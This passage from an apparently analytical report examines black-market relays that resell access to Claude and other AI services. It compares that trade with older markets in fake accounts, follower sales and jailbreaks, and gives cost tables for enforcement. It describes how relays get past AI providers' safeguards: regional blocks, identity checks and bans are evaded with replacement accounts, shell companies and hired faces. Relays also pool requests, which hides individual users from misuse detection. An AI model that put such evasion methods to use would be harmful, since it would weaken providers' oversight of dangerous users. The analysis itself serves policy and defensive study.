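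If a relay that charges 10% of the official price for Claude starts sending half of the requests to a model that costs it almost nothing, the customer effectively pays 20% of the official price for each answer that still comes from Claude. Researchers could detect this by running the same fingerprint test on the same relays before and after each new check, but no known study has done so.

Reports of a growing market need similar caution. IANS describes rapid growth but gives no sales figures from two different dates to compare. 안's October column repeats the price of about 10% from Qian's May article, so it doesn't show that prices stayed the same over the summer.

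### Should governments pursue the resellers?

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, Lawfare, November 2026) argues that the resellers are breaking the law and that the US government has the tools to act against them. The resellers advertise openly, and some depend on American businesses. Taobao, WeChat and Alipay are Chinese, but resellers also advertise on Microsoft's GitHub, and American courts can reach a shell company in the United States.

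Uren doubted in July that American action would achieve much. The relays have many kinds of paying customers, so stopping a few AI companies from copying models would leave most of the demand in place. Uren thought penalties against particular companies were more promising but would conflict with trade policy. In June, the US government had reportedly prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, then held back to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing.

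Later events may have weakened this argument. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the US government and AI companies were restricting Chinese developers' access to chips and models. Even if the report is right, the restrictions may have little effect on ordinary relay customers, because a student who needs 50 answers is much harder to notice than an AI company that needs millions.

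People also disagree about whether the copying is wrong. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of inconsistency for defending American companies that train on other people's writing while condemning Chinese companies that train on American models' answers. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. This criticism doesn't excuse using stolen cards or another person's identity, which would be wrong whatever the customer did with the answers.

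A more practical objection is that blocking makes use less visible. One ChinaTalk reader predicted "less visible access" through more intermediaries, with more data leaking. Qian makes a similar point about safety. Anthropic uses a system to look for patterns of misuse across accounts, but a relay can mix hundreds of people's requests and spread one person's requests over many accounts. If someone asks for help with a weapon, Anthropic sees the relay's account and address instead of that person's. Banning the account inconveniences the relay's other customers, and the person who asked can continue through another account.

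That is a good reason to worry about relays, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would be safer without regional blocks. Some people in China who would use Claude if it were available there presumably don't bother with a relay, or don't trust one with their code. If, for example, a block stopped 40 of 100 would-be users and sent the other 60 to relays, Anthropic would have fewer users but could no longer identify any of them. Whether that was an improvement would depend on who gave up. If the 40 were mostly students and the 60 included everybody with a harmful purpose, the block would have made dangerous users harder to find without reducing their number. The published evidence covers people who found a relay, and there is no estimate of how many gave up.

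## Where the comparison with social media holds and where it fails

People who have worked on platform safety disagree about how much social media can teach AI companies. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, written for Tech Policy Press by members of the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, argues that AI companies can learn from that history. *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, argues that although platforms have dealt with misuse for two decades, generative AI changes the risks enough to strain the old methods. Both pieces discuss safety in general, but the nine cases allow a closer comparison for paid evasion.

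### The nine cases side by side

"Unknown" means that no measurement or report is publicly known.

| Good sold | Price | Who did what | Main enforcement | Measured effect and duration | Where the trade went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Twitter accounts | $10–200 per 1,000 | Suppliers sold email accounts, internet addresses and solved CAPTCHAs to account makers | One mass suspension, 2013 | 90% of new purchases dead at first, 54% two weeks later | The same sellers restocked |
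| Phone verification | Average of $0.08–4.93 per code in five countries | SIM farms supplied numbers; customers registered accounts | Google's limits on some operators, 2014; police raid, 2025 | Google account prices regained their old level, duration unknown; effect of raid unknown | Other internet phone services and reused numbers; after the raid, unknown |
| Break-ins and account recovery to order | $77–385 for Gmail; $1,200–7,000 to recover an Instagram account | Hackers broke in; brokers found customers; bribed staff reopened accounts | Extra login checks; dismissals and lawsuits | Hackers failed on over half of Gmail targets in 2018; effect of dismissals unknown | One seller switched to usernames and badges; otherwise unknown |
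| Followers and likes | $20–70 a month for likes on Instagram, 2017 | Some sellers used bought accounts, others their customers' accounts | Blocking and delayed removal | Sellers evaded blocks within days or weeks; no reaction to delayed removal in six weeks | Other internet networks |
| Microsoft accounts from Storm-1152 | Unknown | The group made accounts; its customers carried out attacks | Court seizures, 2023 and 2024 | 97% less output over about seven months | A new website within seven weeks; lost customers unknown |
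| Criminal chatbots | Mostly $8–100 a month | AI companies or open-weight developers made the models; sellers wrapped them | OpenAI retired old models for unrelated reasons, 2024 | Three of nine services still down two months later | Unknown |
| Jailbreaks | No verified underground sale; bounties up to $50,000 | Some finders posted them free; others built subscriptions on them | New classifiers | Success rate down from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests, duration unknown | Unknown |
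| Stolen AI keys and logins | Up to 97% below the official price | Thieves, checkers and resellers | Cancelled keys, spending caps and a Microsoft lawsuit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relay access | Usually 10–30% of the official price | Separate suppliers of accounts, codes, cards and identities; relay operators; retailers | Regional blocks, identity checks and an ownership rule | Unknown | Replacement accounts, shell companies and hired faces |

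The effects of enforcement are much better measured in the older cases than for AI. Twitter, Google and Instagram worked with researchers who could see what happened after a crackdown, while the figures for AI come from a company's own jailbreak tests and the accidental effect of retiring some models. We therefore know more about how AI services differ from social networks than about how much those differences matter.

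### What the trades have in common

**Shared suppliers** are the best-documented similarity. According to DomainTools, the Vietnamese-language shop that sells ChatGPT and X accounts also lists internet phone numbers, Apple IDs and VPN subscriptions. A customer could buy an AI account there along with most of what they would need to hide who is using it.

People were selling verified identities before AI companies started asking for ID. Another shop in the same survey offers TikTok accounts that have apparently passed China's real-name check. It advertises accounts for about $3.20, though that price may be for unverified ones. Qian sees a longer pattern in which China's internet censorship created a business in VPNs and identity checks created one in faked identities. The pattern is plausible, but Qian gives no figures on how many people gave up at each barrier.

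**Cheap goods sell beside expensive ones** in both trades. Breaking into a chosen person's Gmail cost thousands of times more than a fake Twitter account. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains why. A mass attack costs about the same however many victims it has, but a targeted attacker has to work on each one and so needs victims worth far more than average. A criminal chatbot for $8 a month and a jailbreak that takes experts hours to find seem to be a similar pair, but the comparison is weaker because the only known high prices for jailbreaks are bounties.

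**Sellers recover quickly from single takedowns.** Qian says that suppliers can help set up a new relay within hours of a ban, and attack-for-hire sites took a median of 19 hours to return after the 2022 seizures. But those sites lost most of their visitors, and nobody has checked whether replacement relays also lose most of theirs. Cutting off a relay's other suppliers is also difficult. Okta reported one relay to Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of mid-July 2026, had declined to act on a second address.

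**Many sellers cheat.** One charged Okta's researchers $40 for an AI video account that would supposedly become a paid membership after the free trial. The offer was a fraud, and a criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers. Sellers of stolen AI logins now advertise money-back guarantees and round-the-clock support, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, much as account shops do. Such promises mean less from a relay because its customers can't easily tell which model is answering.

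### Inspecting requests before answering

Twitter had little evidence against a fake account until it started tweeting, and it missed most of the idle ones. An AI company receives every request sent to its own service and can refuse before any harm is done, so enforcement against forbidden output should work better than it has on social media. The evidence for this is moderately strong, since experts now need hours to find some jailbreaks that once took minutes, although they still find them.

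Inspecting requests is less useful against resale, because a request to fix a program looks much the same whether the programmer paid Anthropic or a relay. Anthropic has to look for other signs. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to recognise account abuse in Asian time zones. Anthropic said it would remove the system because it had developed other ways of detecting abuse.

AI companies also find it harder to act secretly. Instagram could delete fake follows a day later without the sellers reacting. The nearest AI equivalent is to give suspicious customers a weaker model's answers without telling them. After a June 2026 backlash over silent downgrades, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Unlike deleting a fake follow, a silent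 downgrade can deprive honest users of something they paid for. But notifying them means that relay operators also learn when their accounts are under suspicion.

### Buyers who only want a discount

Anyone can open a Twitter account for free, so people who just want to use Twitter have no reason to buy one. AI answers cost money to produce, and a discount attracts people whose requests are harmless. One relay that Okta examined advertises access at 5–15% of the official price. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using a relay as misconduct in itself, because researchers may live where official access isn't offered or be unable to afford it.

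These buyers make the AI trade larger and probably harder to suppress. The evidence that they exist is strong, but their share of sales is unknown. AI companies could win some of them back by lowering prices or serving more countries, whereas Twitter had nothing comparable to offer a spammer.

An AI company also has a stronger financial reason than a social network to act against farmed accounts, because people who farm free credits use up expensive computing, while fake users can make a social network look more popular. The scale of this farming is hard to determine. The 105,000 attempted sign-ups at an AI video company took one month according to Kirk but just over three years according to Okta's technical report, so the daily rate was either about 3,400 or about 93.

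### The cost of keeping one AI account

The invented relay from the discussion of identity checks also illustrates what an AI account costs for each day it works. The relay buys a $200 monthly plan and resells $2,000 worth of use at 15% of the official price, which brings in $300 a month, or $10 a day. Here it also pays 10 cents for a phone code, and $30 for a verified identity if the AI company asks for one.

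The table is based on the assumptions that customers spread their use evenly over the month and that the company refunds nothing after a ban. No AI company has published how long such accounts last, so the table gives figures for 30 days and 10 days.

| Enforcement | Cost of account | Life | Cost per working day | Relay's daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity check, slow bans | $200.10 | 30 days | $6.67 | $3.33 profit |
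| Identity check, slow bans | $230.10 | 30 days | $7.67 | $2.33 profit |
| No identity check, fast bans | $200.10 | 10 days | $20.01 | $10.01 loss |
| Identity check, fast bans | $230.10 | 10 days | $23.01 | $13.01 loss |

With both measures in place, a relay with 100 accounts would lose about $1,300 a day, so it would have to close, cheat its customers or raise its price.

Raising the price of evasion might work, but the relay could still break even by charging about 35% of the official price. To remove that discount, the AI company would have to ban accounts after about three and a half days on average. Even then, people in countries without official access might pay more than the official price.

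Now suppose an attacker wants one answer that would help them break into a bank. They buy the same account, with a verified identity, for $230.10 and finish in an afternoon, long before either ban. This buyer cares about the total cost compared with the value of the answer.

Even much stricter enforcement might not be enough to stop an attacker. Suppose the company bans an account after a single refused request. At GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, the attacker would need about 12 accounts on average and spend about $2,700. That would deter somebody who was just curious, but not somebody who expected to steal $100,000. A cheaper subscription plan would reduce the cost. The company could still stop the attacker by linking the 12 accounts, or by building a safeguard that repeated attempts don't get past.

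*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that criminals who attack ordinary internet users must make a profit on average, so many technically possible attacks aren't worth attempting. The argument applies well to a bulk reseller, but not to somebody who wants to hurt people and is willing to lose money doing it.

In Google's data on account break-ins, too, the same check stopped bulk attackers more reliably than determined ones. The security company Duo reports that a code texted to the owner's phone blocked 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Targeted attacks got past the code six times as often as bulk phishing. These attackers wanted to enter other people's accounts, so the percentages don't carry over to AI.

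Because one answer may be enough to do harm, account bans protect less against AI misuse than they did against spam. For now this argument rests mostly on reasoning, since none of the four AI cases includes a documented disaster caused by a single purchased answer. Much criminal use still needs volume. According to Martin, the automated hacking tools behind this autumn's attacks search exhaustively and are easy to detect, though Britain's cyber security agency warns that future versions may be harder to spot.

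### Leaving for an open-weight model

A banned AI customer can switch to an open-weight model, and the loss of quality is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

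Switching to an open-weight model may also save money. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The estimates use advertised prices for hosted access, so costs would differ for somebody who bought the hardware. No defenders responded to the attack in the simulated networks.

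Banned users can switch to open-weight models, which makes bans on AI accounts less effective at preventing harm than bans on social media accounts. There is strong evidence that these models are good enough for many attacks, but only weak evidence on how many people switch to them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) cites both open-weight models and underground sales of jailbroken models as reasons criminals face fewer barriers, but doesn't estimate how many criminals use each.

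Keeping attackers on older models can still be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, whereas delaying a spam campaign has no such lasting benefit. The gap between open-weight and closed models could also widen again. AISI's results don't show whether open-weight developers can match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

### Customers whom the provider can't see

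Once researchers had identified a service that sold Instagram followers, they could easily find its customers, because the followers appeared on the customers' own accounts. A relay's customers leave no such trace with the AI company.

Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same route as a programmer in a blocked country. This makes the forecast worse for AI companies and the trade harder to measure. There is strong evidence that relays hide their customers, but it is unknown how many of those customers are dangerous, and there may be very few.

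### AI that helps both sides

Sellers can use AI to fake faces for identity checks and imitate ordinary users, and AI companies can use it to screen requests. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely than defenders can. When Chismon wrote this in September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the agency reported a marked rise in attacks.

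Chismon was writing about hacking in general. A hospital may hesitate to let AI change its network automatically, but an AI company can let software suspend a suspicious account and restore it later if that was a mistake. I expect AI to help sellers slightly at first, but the evidence for this is weak. A useful study would compare the cost of AI-assisted registration with the cost of detecting it.

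### What stricter checks cost legitimate users

Faster bans would do the most damage to the relay in the example, but they also leave less time to check for mistakes. The number of bans is already rising, according to Anthropic (2025, 2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 |

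In the second half of the year, Anthropic overturned about 12 of every 10,000 bans, roughly 20 times the rate of apparent mistakes in Twitter's 2013 purge. The comparison is rough, because Twitter was removing accounts that matched known sellers' patterns, and people who pay for an AI service have more reason to appeal. The true number of mistakes could be much higher in both cases. If 1% of Anthropic's bans were wrong, that would be 14,500 accounts, more than eight times the number it restored.

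One mistaken ban can also affect many people. In April 2026 a company lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts, apparently because of a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. The company could appeal only through an online form, which other users said they had been filling in for months without success. In a separate incident, OpenAI acknowledged wrongly suspending some users and restored their access in under three hours on 5 June, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

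Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing suspicious. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of American government services, explains that blind people who rely on a screen reader can't complete a facial liveness check on their own. A blind customer may have to ask for help or go without the service, even though a relay can get through the same check by paying somebody else to take it.

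McIlroy-Young (2025) argues in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* that automated age checks misjudge minorities and poorer users more often, partly because of differences in the cameras people own, and that users can easily get around them. Checking a face against a photo ID is a different task, so its error rates may differ.

Wrongly excluded customers may become buyers in the evasion market. Instagram users paid brokers when Meta didn't answer their appeals, and a programmer who loses a Claude account could turn to a relay for the same reason. No known study has counted how many wrongly excluded customers do this.
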